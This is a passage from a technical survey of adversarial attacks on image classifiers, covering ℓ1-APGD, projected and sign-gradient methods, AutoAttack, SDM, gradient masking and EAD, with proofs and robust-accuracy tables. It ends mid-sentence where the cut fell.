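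The number of entries changed depends on how far each one can move before reaching 0 or 1. If the pixel values are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, these distances are too, and the number of changed entries is the number of uniform draws needed for their sum to reach $\varepsilon$. Each draw averages one half, which suggests slightly more than $2\varepsilon$ entries. Proposition 2.3 gives the exact expectation and a lower bound of $(\lfloor3\varepsilon\rfloor+1)/2$. For $\varepsilon=12$, the bound is 18.5 and the expectation is about 24.7. Pixel values in real photographs are not independent and uniform, so this is a guideline rather than a prediction for any particular image.

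### ℓ1-APGD

About 25 entries per step is still too few when an image has 3,072 and the attack has 100 iterations. Croce and Hein therefore designed ℓ1-APGD to begin with dense steps and make them sparser as it runs. (APGD, or Auto-PGD, is their earlier gradient attack for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, which adjusts its own step size.) Each iteration of ℓ1-APGD takes the $k$ entries with the largest gradients and moves each by $\eta/k$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, so the step has ℓ1 length $\eta$. It then applies the exact projection.

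At the start, $k$ is 20% of all entries, or about 614 on CIFAR-10, and $\eta=\varepsilon$. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack resets both numbers:

- It counts the non-zero entries of the best perturbation so far and sets $k$ to that count divided by 1.5, so that the next steps are sparser than the perturbation they refine.
- If the new $k$ is at least 95% of the old one, the perturbation has stopped getting sparser, and the attack divides $\eta$ by 1.5, but never goes below $\varepsilon/10$.
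- If $k$ has dropped by more than that, $\eta$ returns to $\varepsilon$ and the attack restarts from the best perturbation.

Croce and Hein observed that the average sparsity of the steps ended up around $2\varepsilon$, with some variation between networks, even though that value does not appear in these rules.

A second version runs the attack at three radii. The perturbations with the highest loss tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the admissible set, and an attack confined to the set may need many iterations to find them. These points are in the interior of a larger ball, so the attack spends the first 30% of its iterations with budget $3\varepsilon$, the next 30% with $2\varepsilon$ and the last 40% with $\varepsilon$. It always stays within the pixel range and projects its current perturbation onto the smaller set each time the budget shrinks. Only the last phase produces admissible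 perturbations.

The extra machinery costs little time. For 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, SLIDE took about 25 seconds and ℓ1-APGD 27.

### Effect on measured robustness

Croce and Hein isolated the effect of the projection on two CIFAR-10 networks, one they had trained against ℓ1 attacks and one Rice and colleagues had trained against ℓ2 attacks. They ran two older ℓ1 attacks, SLIDE and one by Maini and colleagues, and both versions of ℓ1-APGD, each with the exact and the approximate projection. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost all cases. The gain was slight for the older attacks and large for ℓ1-APGD, and greater on the network trained against ℓ2 attacks. They report this comparison only as plots, so the precise differences in robust accuracy are not available.

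Croce and Hein's tables compare complete attacks, which also differ in step sparsity and step size. On 11 of 12 networks, the three-radius ℓ1-APGD left the lowest robust accuracy of all the attacks tested at $\varepsilon=12$ and 100 iterations. Croce and Hein also tried five sparsity levels for SLIDE, and even the best level for each network left higher robust accuracy than ℓ1-APGD on the same 11.

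The exception was a defence by Xiao and colleagues that makes gradients uninformative, which an exact projection cannot correct. The defence's robust accuracy was 41.4% under ℓ1-APGD but 20.2% under Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores.

Croce and Hein combined several attacks into ℓ1-AutoAttack. It runs ℓ1-APGD with two different losses, five times for 100 iterations each, along with a minimum-norm attack called FAB and 5,000 queries of Square Attack. Square Attack normally places a candidate on the surface of the ball and clips it, but this worked poorly for ℓ1, so they enlarge the candidate by a factor of 3 and apply the exact projection.

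The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at $\varepsilon=12$ on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD each ran for 100 iterations, and EAD ran nine searches of 1,000 iterations each.

| Network and training | SLIDE | ℓ1-APGD | EAD | ℓ1-AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein, ℓ1 | 66.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 60.3 | – |
| Maini et al. (MSD), three norms | 53.2 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 46.5 | 53.0 |
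| Rice et al., ℓ2 | 32.3 | 27.1 | 33.9 | 24.0 | – |
| Carmon et al., ℓ∞ | 19.7 | 13.1 | 26.2 | 8.3 | – |
| Xu and Yang, ℓ∞ | 18.2 | 10.9 | 18.1 | 7.6 | 59.6 |

The drop from 59.6% to 7.6% in the last row is far too large to be due to the projection, since even SLIDE leaves only 18.2%. The original evaluation must have been much weaker in other ways. The correction in the second row is more typical.

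In a harder comparison, Croce and Hein tested ℓ1-AutoAttack against a pool of five attacks it does not contain, counting an image as broken if any of the five broke it. With less than half of the pool's total computation, ℓ1-AutoAttack left a lower robust accuracy on seven of the 12 networks and tied on one. On the other four, it did worse by at most 0.7 points. On ImageNet, whose images are much larger, they used $\varepsilon=60$. ℓ1-APGD left 6.3% robust accuracy on a network trained for ℓ∞, against 11.5% for SLIDE.

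### Training at a budget of 12

Adversarial training computes perturbations that maximise the current network's loss and trains on the perturbed images. Before 2021, it worked poorly for ℓ1. Maini and colleagues reported that a network trained this way had a robust accuracy below 8% at $\varepsilon=12$.

Croce and Hein reproduced the failure by training a network with a 10-step SLIDE attack. The network initially became robust to both SLIDE and a 100-step ℓ1-APGD. Around training iteration 4,000, its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell close to zero, while it remained very robust to SLIDE, the attack used in training. Raising the share of entries that SLIDE changes per step from 1% to 5% prevented this catastrophic overfitting, but the final robust accuracy was only about 50%.

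Training with 10 steps of single-radius ℓ1-APGD did not collapse. The resulting network classified 87.1% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 59.7% under the pool of five other attacks, 7.9 points higher than the next best network, and 60.3% under ℓ1-AutoAttack. The pool lowered accuracy slightly more than ℓ1-AutoAttack did, which suggests a little overfitting to the attack used in training, as Croce and Hein note.

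They are not sure what explains the difference, but they hypothesise that SLIDE's perturbations all have similar sparsity, so the network is never trained on the rest of the admissible set, whereas ℓ1-APGD varies the sparsity from image to image. If so, the adaptive sparsity may matter more for training than the projection does. The experiment cannot settle this because the two training attacks differ in several respects.

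### ℓ1 evaluation since 2021

ℓ1-AutoAttack became a reference method, but no standard ranking of ℓ1 defences grew up around it. In 2023 Liang and colleagues noted that RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, covered only ℓ2 and ℓ∞. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues still found that available benchmarks did not cover sparse perturbations.

Liang and colleagues used ℓ1-APGD to test two ImageNet networks, one trained against ℓ2 attacks and the other against perturbations measured by a perceptual distance. Both fell to 0% robust accuracy. But the ℓ1 budget was 1,200, 20 times what Croce and Hein used on ImageNet, so the result provides little evidence about robustness to smaller perturbations.

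Later comparisons have focused on giving every attack the same resources. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 attack implementations in *AttackBench*, across the four norms and under a common limit on forward and backward passes. They found five programming errors and large differences between implementations of supposedly the same attack. An ℓ1 result can therefore depend as much on the software library as on the method.

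Scionis and colleagues built on this work. They combined minimum-norm attacks into ensembles and compared them with AutoAttack over the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. In ℓ1, their ensemble matched or exceeded AutoAttack on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 passes per image, and on all 13 with 12,000. An attacker with enough computation therefore no longer needs ℓ1-AutoAttack to get the tightest available estimate of robust accuracy.

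Weaker tests remain in use. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, uses only EAD for ℓ1, with budgets from 1 to 10, and its experiments cover ten CIFAR-10 networks from the ℓ∞ leaderboard. In Croce and Hein's tests at $\varepsilon=12$, robust accuracy was higher under EAD than under ℓ1-AutoAttack on all 12 networks. The gap was wide on several networks trained for ℓ∞, including the one by Carmon and colleagues. Testing such networks with EAD alone is therefore likely to overstate their ℓ1 robustness.

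## Projected gradient attacks at a fixed budget

A fixed-budget attack minimises $f(\delta)+\iota_C(\delta)$, where $f$ is the negative loss and $C$ the admissible set. One proximal gradient iteration takes the current perturbation $\delta$ to

$$\delta^+=P_C\big(\delta-t\nabla f(\delta)\big).$$

The attacker runs the network on $x+\delta$, computes the gradient by backpropagation, moves against it with step size $t$, and projects the result onto $C$. Completing the square shows that the same point solves

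$$\delta^+=\arg\min_{p\in C}\Big\{f(\delta)+\langle\nabla f(\delta),p-\delta\rangle+\frac1{2t}\|p-\delta\|_2^2\Big\},$$

the form in which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* explains the method. Each iteration replaces $f$ with its linear approximation at $\delta$ and penalises distance from $\delta$, because the approximation is reliable only nearby.

### The descent inequality

Suppose that $C$ is closed and convex, and that $f$ is smooth in the sense that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved:

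$$\|\nabla f(p)-\nabla f(\delta)\|_2\le\beta\|p-\delta\|_2\quad\text{for all }p,\delta\in C.$$

(Most texts write $L$ for this constant, but here $L$ is the loss.) The function $f$ need not be convex.

The first ingredient is an upper bound on $f$. The segment from $\delta$ to $p$ lies in $C$, so integrating along it gives

$$\begin{aligned}f(p)-f(\delta)-\langle\nabla f(\delta),p-\delta\rangle&=\int_0^1\langle\nabla f(\delta+s(p-\delta))-\nabla f(\delta),\,p-\delta\rangle\,ds\\&\le\int_0^1\beta s\|p-\delta\|_2^2\,ds=\frac\beta2\|p-\delta\|_2^2.\end{aligned}$$

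The second ingredient comes from the projection. With $v=\delta-t\nabla f(\delta)$, the vector $v-\delta^+$ lies in the normal cone of $C$ at $\delta^+$, so $\langle v-\delta^+,p-\delta^+\rangle\le0$ for every $p\in C$. Choosing $p=\delta$ and rearranging,

$$\langle\nabla f(\delta),\delta^+-\delta\rangle\le-\frac1t\|\delta^+-\delta\|_2^2.$$

Now set $p=\delta^+$ in the upper bound and write $G_t(\delta)=(\delta-\delta^+)/t$ for the gradient mapping, which is the step taken divided by the step size. The two inequalities together give

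$$f(\delta^+)\le f(\delta)-t\Big(1-\frac{\beta t}2\Big)\|G_t(\delta)\|_2^2.$$

Any step size below $2/\beta$ therefore lowers $f$, unless the step has length zero. If $t\le1/\beta$, the bracket is at least one half, so each iteration lowers $f$ by at least $\tfrac t2\|G_t(\delta)\|_2^2$.

Add this up over $K$ iterations starting from $\delta^0$. The intermediate values of $f$ cancel, and the total decrease cannot exceed $f(\delta^0)-f^\star$, where $f^\star$ is the minimum of $f$ on $C$. Hence

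$$\min_{0\le k<K}\|G_t(\delta^k)\|_2^2\le\frac{2\,(f(\delta^0)-f^\star)}{tK}.$$

The smallest gradient mapping shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt K$, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations. Without constraints, $G_t(\delta)$ is $\nabla f(\delta)$, and the inequality becomes the standard rate for gradient descent.

### Near-stationarity is not the worst case

The gradient mapping is zero exactly when a projected gradient step leaves $\delta$ where it is, which is the stationarity condition from the first section. A small gradient mapping also limits what the attacker could still gain to first order. Applying the projection inequality to an arbitrary $p\in C$, and then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

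$$\max_{p\in C}\langle-\nabla f(\delta),p-\delta\rangle\le\big(D+t\|\nabla f(\delta)\|_2\big)\|G_t(\delta)\|_2,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two points of $C$.

None of this guarantees that the perturbation is the most harmful one. In a one-pixel example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, suppose that a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by $0.2\delta+10\delta^2-40\delta^3$. The slope at $\delta=0$ is positive, so an attack that starts from the clean image increases $\delta$ and stops at $\delta=0.1$, where the loss has risen by 0.08 and the gradient mapping is zero. The loss would have risen by 0.12 at $\delta=-0.1$, but it first falls as $\delta$ decreases from zero.

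The smoothness assumption fails for many networks, including those with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in the input, and their gradient jumps between linear regions. The gradients at two arbitrarily close points on either side of a boundary can differ by a fixed amount, so no finite $\beta$ satisfies the assumption.

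A ReLU network may have no finite $\beta$ on $C$, in which case the convergence proof does not apply and its conclusion can also fail. For example, two ReLUs are enough to build $f(\delta)=|\delta-0.02|$. With $t=0.04$, gradient steps starting from $\delta=0$ alternate between 0.04 and 0, so the objective stays at 0.02 and the gradient mapping keeps size 1. A smaller fixed step generally narrows the oscillation without ending it. Networks with smooth activations have a finite $\beta$ on $C$, but the attacker rarely knows it and picks the step size by trial.

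### Stepping along the sign

Attack papers mostly use a different step. Let $w=-\nabla f(\delta)$ be the gradient of the loss, which the attacker wants to follow uphill. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, takes one step from the clean image, $\delta=\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$. Its iterative version takes several smaller steps. PGD, in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017, starts from a random point in the ball and repeats

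$$\delta^+=P_C\big(\delta+\alpha\operatorname{sign}(w)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the change per pixel. Apart from clipping, every pixel with a non-zero partial derivative moves by the same amount.

For the ℓ∞ norm this step is the exact solution of a small problem. Take all admissible perturbations within $\alpha$ of the current one in every entry, and maximise the linearised loss over them:

$$\max_{p}\;\langle w,p-\delta\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad p\in C,\quad\|p-\delta\|_\infty\le\alpha.$$

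The set $C$ restricts entry $i$ to an interval $[l_i,u_i]$, which combines the budget with the pixel range, so the problem can be solved separately for each entry. The best $p_i$ is the largest allowed value, $\min\{\delta_i+\alpha,u_i\}$, if $w_i>0$, and the smallest, $\max\{\delta_i-\alpha,l_i\}$, if $w_i<0$. A sign step followed by clipping produces these values. If $w_i=0$, every allowed value is equally good, and the sign step leaves the entry unchanged. With $\alpha=\varepsilon$ and $\delta=0$, the small box covers all of $C$, so FGSM with clipping solves the linearised problem over all of $C$.

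Other norms lack this property. For example, if the current perturbation in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 is $(0.5,0)$, the gradient points along $(1,1)$ and the step length is 0.1, then stepping along the gradient and rescaling gives about $(0.496,0.062)$. The point $(0.49,0.0995)$ is also in the ball and within 0.1 of the current perturbation, and it has a larger inner product with the gradient.

A second reading connects the sign step to the gradient step. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, put the squared partial derivatives $w_i^2$ on the diagonal of a matrix $V$. Then

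$$V^{-1/2}w=\operatorname{sign}(w),$$

as long as no $w_i$ is zero. PGD is thus a projected gradient method in which entry $i$ has its own step size $\alpha/|w_i|$, set by the gradient it is about to rescale. Clipping remains the right projection, because the nearest point of a box is the same however one weights the entries.

The step size $\alpha/|w_i|$ grows without limit as the partial derivative shrinks, so the descent proof no longer applies. For example, we can replace the kinked objective above with the smooth $f(\delta)=\tfrac12(\delta-0.02)^2$, for which $\beta=1$. Each gradient step with $t=0.5$ halves the distance to 0.02. Sign steps of 0.04 go from 0 to 0.04 and back, as they did with the kinked objective. The gradient at both points has size 0.02, so the effective step size is $0.04/0.02=2=2/\beta$, the value at which the descent inequality no longer guarantees a decrease.

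Tao and colleagues cite convex counterexamples of this kind and object that PGD is not guaranteed to reach the maximum loss even on easy problems. In many attacks this flaw is less serious than it may seem. If the loss keeps rising as an entry moves towards its limit, clipping holds the entry there and it cannot oscillate. An entry can oscillate when its best value lies strictly between the limits, but in one dimension the oscillation is no wider than the step.

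### Three iterations or five thousand

Suppose the loss gradient is $(2,1)$ everywhere, $C$ is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, the pixel range adds no further constraint, and the attack starts from zero. The best perturbation is the corner $(0.1,0.1)$.

| Iteration | Sign steps, $\alpha=0.04$ | Gradient steps, $t=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.04, 0.04) | (0.04, 0.02) |
| 2 | (0.08, 0.08) | (0.08, 0.04) |
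| 3 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.06) |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.08) |
| 5 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |

The first step moves the first entry equally far in both columns. The gradient method falls behind because the second entry, with half the slope, moves half as fast.

Dividing the gradient by 1,000 gives $(0.002,0.001)$. The sign steps do not change and still reach the corner in three iterations. The gradient steps now move the second entry by only 0.00002 at a time, so they need 5,000 iterations to reach the corner. After 100 iterations, a common limit, they have reached only $(0.004,0.002)$ and achieved one thirtieth of the maximum possible increase in loss.

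In theory the gradient method could compensate, since dividing the loss by 1,000 also divides $\beta$ by 1,000 and permits a larger $t$. But gradient sizes differ between images and during a single attack, so no fixed $t$ suits them all. Dividing the gradient by its largest entry before taking a step of 0.04 would also remove the dependence on scale. That attack takes five iterations at any scale, so the sign step's remaining advantage is that it moves entries with small gradients as fast as those with large ones.

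Replacing the loss with any increasing function of it multiplies the gradient by a positive number, which does not change the signs of its entries. Cross-entropy and the negated probability of the correct label therefore give the same sign steps in exact arithmetic.

### Schedules, momentum and restarts

The iterative version of FGSM usually sets $\alpha=\varepsilon/T$ for $T$ iterations. The perturbation then cannot leave the ball, but it reaches the boundary only in entries whose gradient sign never changes. With ten iterations, one step in the wrong direction leaves an entry at $0.8\varepsilon$. With larger steps, an entry can still reach the boundary after a sign change. A common setting on CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $\alpha=2/255$, which lets an entry cross the whole ball in eight steps.

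With constant steps, the attack keeps oscillating. Steps proportional to $1/\sqrt k$ at iteration $k$ shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the attack can still travel any distance. These steps also do not depend on $T$, which Tao and colleagues consider a practical advantage because one can extend a run without restarting it.

Momentum averages out changes of direction. The standard momentum attack, MI-FGSM, accumulates

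$$g\leftarrow\mu g+\frac{w}{\|w\|_1}$$

and steps along $\operatorname{sign}(g)$. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm prevents iterations with large gradients from dominating the sum. Tao and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-34 on 1,000 ImageNet images with $\varepsilon=8/255$ and ten iterations. Iterative FGSM already fooled it on 99.6% of them and momentum raised this to 100%, so the test hardly separates the attacks. The difference appeared when they showed the same perturbed images to another network, Inception-v3, which failed on 20.6% without momentum and 36.8% with it.

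Their own method, AdaMI, divides by a running average of past momentum instead of taking the sign, which raised the 36.8% to 38.4%. They also prove that it converges, but the proof assumes a concave loss and applies to the average of all the perturbations, whereas the algorithm returns the last one. They justify assuming concavity by arguing that the ball is small and that a successful attack ends at a higher loss than it started from. A convex loss can rise in the same way, so the theorem has little bearing on deep networks.

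Restarts help the attack avoid poor local solutions. In the one-pixel example above, the attack from the clean image always stopped at the worse end of the interval. Starts below about −0.0095 lead to the better end, and a uniformly random start falls there 45% of the time. With five independent starts, the chance of finding the better end at least once is 95%. For an image with thousands of entries, the chance may not be as high.

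### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, starts with a step size of $\eta=2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the ball in one step, and combines a sign step with momentum:

$$\begin{aligned}z&=P_C\big(\delta^k+\eta\operatorname{sign}(w)\big),\\ \delta^{k+1}&=P_C\big(\delta^k+0.75\,(z-\delta^k)+0.25\,(\delta^k-\delta^{k-1})\big).\end{aligned}$$

At preset checkpoints, the attack halves $\eta$ if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, which happens when entries oscillate. It also halves $\eta$ if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint. After halving, it continues from the best perturbation found so far. The ℓ1 version in the previous section works the same way but also adapts the sparsity of the step.

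AutoAttack combines APGD with the minimum-norm attack FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack, and counts an image as robust only if every attack fails. It runs APGD with cross-entropy and with a second loss, the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change that ratio.

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that APGD, which adapts its step size, succeeded only slightly more often than PGD on an adversarially trained ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$. PGD succeeded on 56.55% of the images using 500 steps of 2/255, and APGD succeeded on 57.28% using ten restarts of 50 iterations. Less than 0.03% of the dataset fell to PGD but not to APGD.

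### Stopping too early

A fixed iteration limit may end an attack while the loss is still rising. APGD and FAB often find their best point after AutoAttack's default limit of 100 iterations. Liang and colleagues tested this with limits of 500 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and concluded that even these can be too low. They present the results as histograms and don't give the percentage of images affected.

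A later and higher loss need not change the label, so the effect on robust accuracy can be much smaller. The same authors built PWCF, a general constrained solver that stops when stationarity and constraint violation meet set tolerances, or at an iteration limit. Pooling PWCF's perturbations with APGD's lowered robust accuracy only slightly:

| Dataset and budget | APGD, both losses | APGD and PWCF, both losses |
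|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 80.92% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 67.33% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 40.86% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 45.20% | 45.12% |

On these networks, adding PWCF to APGD lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points, and PWCF took about ten times as long as APGD. Running APGD with both losses made a larger difference. On ImageNet-100 with the ℓ2 budget, robust accuracy was 42.44% under cross-entropy alone, 44.06% under the margin loss alone, and 40.86% under the two together. On CIFAR-10, the margin loss was the stronger of the two when used alone.

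### What the path of an attack reveals

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every iterate of 20-step ℓ∞ attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Durgule trained three versions of a small convolutional network, one on clean images and two on adversarial images with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Each attack started from one random point and used a step size of a quarter of the budget. The attacks used 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

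Robust accuracy, measured separately with three restarts, differed sharply between the networks. The accuracy of the network trained on clean images fell to zero at both budgets. The network trained at 0.1 kept 72.98% at that budget and 8.35% at 0.2, while the one trained at 0.2 kept 75.26% and 68.24% at the same two budgets. Yet the average losses of the two adversarially trained networks rose along similar curves and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that a loss curve is a poor guide to robustness, since the accuracies of these two networks differed by almost 60 points at 0.2.

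That comparison mixes two budgets. The 60-point gap appears at 0.2, but the loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks are only 2.3 points apart, so similar curves are to be expected. Durgule also finds that the iteration at which the label first changes separates the networks much better. That evidence rests on a minority of images, though, because at a budget of 0.1 only around 15% of the correctly classified images fail on one network and 11% on the other.

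At the first step, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. In the second network, a single step of 0.025 per pixel was therefore enough, on average, to turn the gradient almost at right angles. The linear approximation behind each step is then inaccurate even over the length of that step, but the descent proof requires it to be accurate there. The study used one dataset and one small architecture, so it cannot show how common this is.

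### High loss, correct label

An attack can also raise the loss without changing the predicted label. Liu and colleagues give an example with ten labels. One perturbation lowered the probability of the correct label to 30.25%, but the network still classified the input correctly because the most probable wrong label had only 20.24%. Another left the correct label at 34.74% and raised a wrong one to 57.45%, which caused a misclassification even though the cross-entropy was lower, at 1.057 against 1.196.

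Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label. If the loss is below $\ln2\approx0.69$, that probability exceeds one half and the prediction must be correct. If the loss is above $\ln10\approx2.30$, the probability is less than one tenth, so some other label scores higher. Between these values, where both examples lie, the loss alone does not determine whether the prediction is correct.

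The Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) attack keeps the usual sign step and clipping but changes the loss in stages. Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label, $p_\tau$ is the highest probability of any wrong label, and $p_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th largest probability overall.

- Stage 1 minimises $p_y$. With sign steps, this is the same as ordinary PGD on cross-entropy.
- Stage 2 starts from the result and, while the network is still right, raises $p_\tau-p_y$.
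- Stage $n$, for $n=3,4,5$, maximises $(p_\tau-p_y)/(p_\tau-p_{(n)})$ while the network is still right. This rewards closing the gap and also pushing the $n$-th label down, so that its probability can go to the strongest wrong label.

SDM repeats the five stages in cycles. A run of 500 iterations has four cycles with 25 steps in each stage.

The table shows attack success rates (%) on CIFAR-10 against ResNet-34 networks trained with four defences, at $\varepsilon=8/255$ and 500 iterations in total. C&W is the older Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses score margins. Liu and colleagues adapted it to a fixed budget.

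| Attack | Standard adversarial training | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55 | 48.47 | 46.91 | 45.10 |
| APGD | 57.28 | 49.37 | 47.66 | 45.96 |
| C&W | 56.28 | 53.70 | 50.63 | 49.28 |
| SDM | 58.79 | 54.43 | 52.92 | 51.04 |

SDM is 4.2 points ahead of APGD on average, but only 1.8 ahead of C&W, an older attack with a different loss. C&W therefore closes more than half of the gap between APGD and SDM. The set-up may also favour SDM, which ran for 500 continuous iterations while APGD restarted after every 50. Liang and colleagues' histograms suggest that 50 iterations are too few.

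On CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, APGD has a higher success rate than SDM at budgets from 16/255 upwards (92.93% against 92.63% at 16/255), which contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that SDM has the highest rate at every budget. They claim only that SDM performs comparably to the full AutoAttack ensemble, and that combining the two gives a stronger result. SDM therefore looks most useful as an addition to an ensemble, or when there is time for only 10 or 20 iterations, because APGD with its restarts is weak in such short runs.

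### Masked gradients and false robustness

All these attacks assume that the gradient points towards higher loss. A defence can break that assumption without making the network harder to fool, a problem usually called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described it in 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

Saturation is the simplest case. With two labels, the gradient of cross-entropy is

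$$\nabla L=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\big(\nabla z_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla z_y\big),$$

where $m$ is the lead of the correct label's score. For $m=20$ the factor is about $2\times10^{-9}$, which makes plain gradient steps useless. Multiply all the scores by ten, and no label changes for any input, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But now $m=200$ and the factor is about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign step can rescue a tiny gradient but not an absent one, since $\operatorname{sign}(0)=0$. PGD stays at its starting point, the label remains correct, and the evaluation counts the image as robust.

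A stationarity check does not detect such a plateau. An attack that uses the margin loss can still move there, because the gradient of that loss is $\nabla z_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla z_y$, without the vanishing factor. The score ratio in AutoAttack helps for the same reason.

Rounding causes a similar failure. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before the network sees it, the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, yet a change large enough to move a pixel to the next level still alters the network's input. To get a usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues keep the rounding in the forward pass and treat it as the identity in the backward pass. Random preprocessing makes the gradient vary from call to call, so the attacker averages it over many draws.

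One of several checks for gradient masking is to compare results across losses and solvers. On the CIFAR-10 network with the ℓ∞ budget, Liang and colleagues' PWCF left 88.71% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 68.20% with the margin loss, so testing with cross-entropy alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about 20 points. On the same network, APGD was less than two points weaker with cross-entropy than with the margin loss. The larger gap therefore came from pairing PWCF with cross-entropy, not from a defence that hides gradients.

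Another check is to run an attack that uses no gradients, which should normally do worse than one that does. On the ℓ2-robust CIFAR-10 network, this held: accuracy was 87.9% under Square Attack and 81.06% under APGD with the margin loss. On the defence by Xiao and colleagues in the previous section, the gradient-free attack did better.

Raising the budget can show whether PGD is failing. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which a deterministic network always assigns to the same class. With ten equally frequent classes, true robust accuracy is then at most 10%. If accuracy under PGD is higher, the attack has failed, and its results at smaller budgets are unreliable too.

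## Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack has no budget, so there is no ball to project onto. The norm moves into the objective, and the wrong label becomes a constraint:

$$\min_\delta\;\|\delta\|+\iota_H(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(\delta)\le0.$$

Here $m(\delta)=z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k$, computed at $x+\delta$, is the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. A tie counts as a mistake. As before, $H$ is the set of perturbations that keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.

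An indicator function could absorb the new constraint too, but then the attacker would have to project onto the set of misclassified images. Projecting the clean image onto that set gives the smallest ℓ2 perturbation, so the projection is as hard as the original problem. Many attacks use a penalty instead:

$$\min_\delta\;c\,\varphi(m(\delta))+\|\delta\|+\iota_H(\delta),$$

where $\varphi$ is an increasing function. The first term is the smooth part $f$ of the composite objective, and the other two make up $g$.

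The attacker must choose the weight $c$. Suppose the attack changes a single pixel value that is far from the limits of its range, and $m(\delta)=1-4\delta$, so the smallest fooling perturbation is 0.25. With the logistic loss $\varphi(m)=\log(1+e^m)$, the minimiser is 0 for $c=0.3$ and 0.12 for $c=0.4$, and neither changes the label. The minimiser is 0.25 for $c=0.5$ and 0.52 for $c=1$, which is more than twice the necessary size. The right weight depends on the slope of $m$, so it differs between images.

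### Searching for the weight

The attack in *EAD* aims for a chosen wrong label $y'$ by minimising

$$c\,\max\Big\{\max_{k\ne y'}z_k-z_{y'},\,-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

within the pixel range. The loss is flat once $y'$ leads by $\kappa$, so the attack has no reason to push further. The combination of ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 terms is the elastic net, which statisticians use to select variables. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the objective of the earlier Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack.

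Carlini and Wagner had removed the constraint that pixels stay in $[0,1]$ by writing each pixel as a rescaled hyperbolic tangent, which always lies in that range. They then ran an ordinary gradient method on the new variables. This approach failed with an ℓ1 term. *EAD* reports that changing $\beta$ hardly affected the resulting perturbations, and attributes this to the inefficiency of subgradient methods on nonsmooth functions.

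EAD therefore takes a gradient step on the smooth terms, soft-thresholds the perturbation by $\beta$ and clips it to the pixel range. The version used in practice is FISTA, an accelerated proximal gradient method, which computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current one:

$$y^{k+1}=\delta^{k+1}+\frac{k}{k+3}\big(\delta^{k+1}-\delta^k\big).$$

For convex objectives with a smooth part, the extra step improves the guaranteed error after $k$ iterations from order $1/k$ to order $1/k^2$. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, but the step adds almost no computation.

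EAD shrinks by $\beta$, which matches its ℓ1 weight only when the step size is 1. At the initial step size of 0.01, a fixed point of the update is stationary for an ℓ1 weight of $\beta/0.01=100\beta$. This effective weight grows as the step size decays. The search over $c$ partly compensates, since a larger $c$ restores the balance between the loss and the ℓ1 term.

The search for $c$ takes most of the computation. The attacker runs the whole optimisation for one value of $c$, lowers $c$ if the run succeeded, raises it if the run failed, and starts again. Each run may pass through many successful perturbations, and EAD returns the smallest one, measured by either the elastic net or the ℓ1 norm. For the comparison in *PDPGD*, EAD used nine search steps of 10,000 iterations each on CIFAR-10, or 90,000 gradients per image.

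EAD's perturbations also transferred well between networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, perturbations computed on an undefended network succeeded nearly 99% of the time against a network with defensive distillation, an early defence that retrains a network on its own output probabilities.

### Starting from a misclassified image

ProxLogBarrier, the attack in *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics*, approaches the decision boundary from the other side. It adds enough random noise to make the network err, then moves back towards the clean image while minimising

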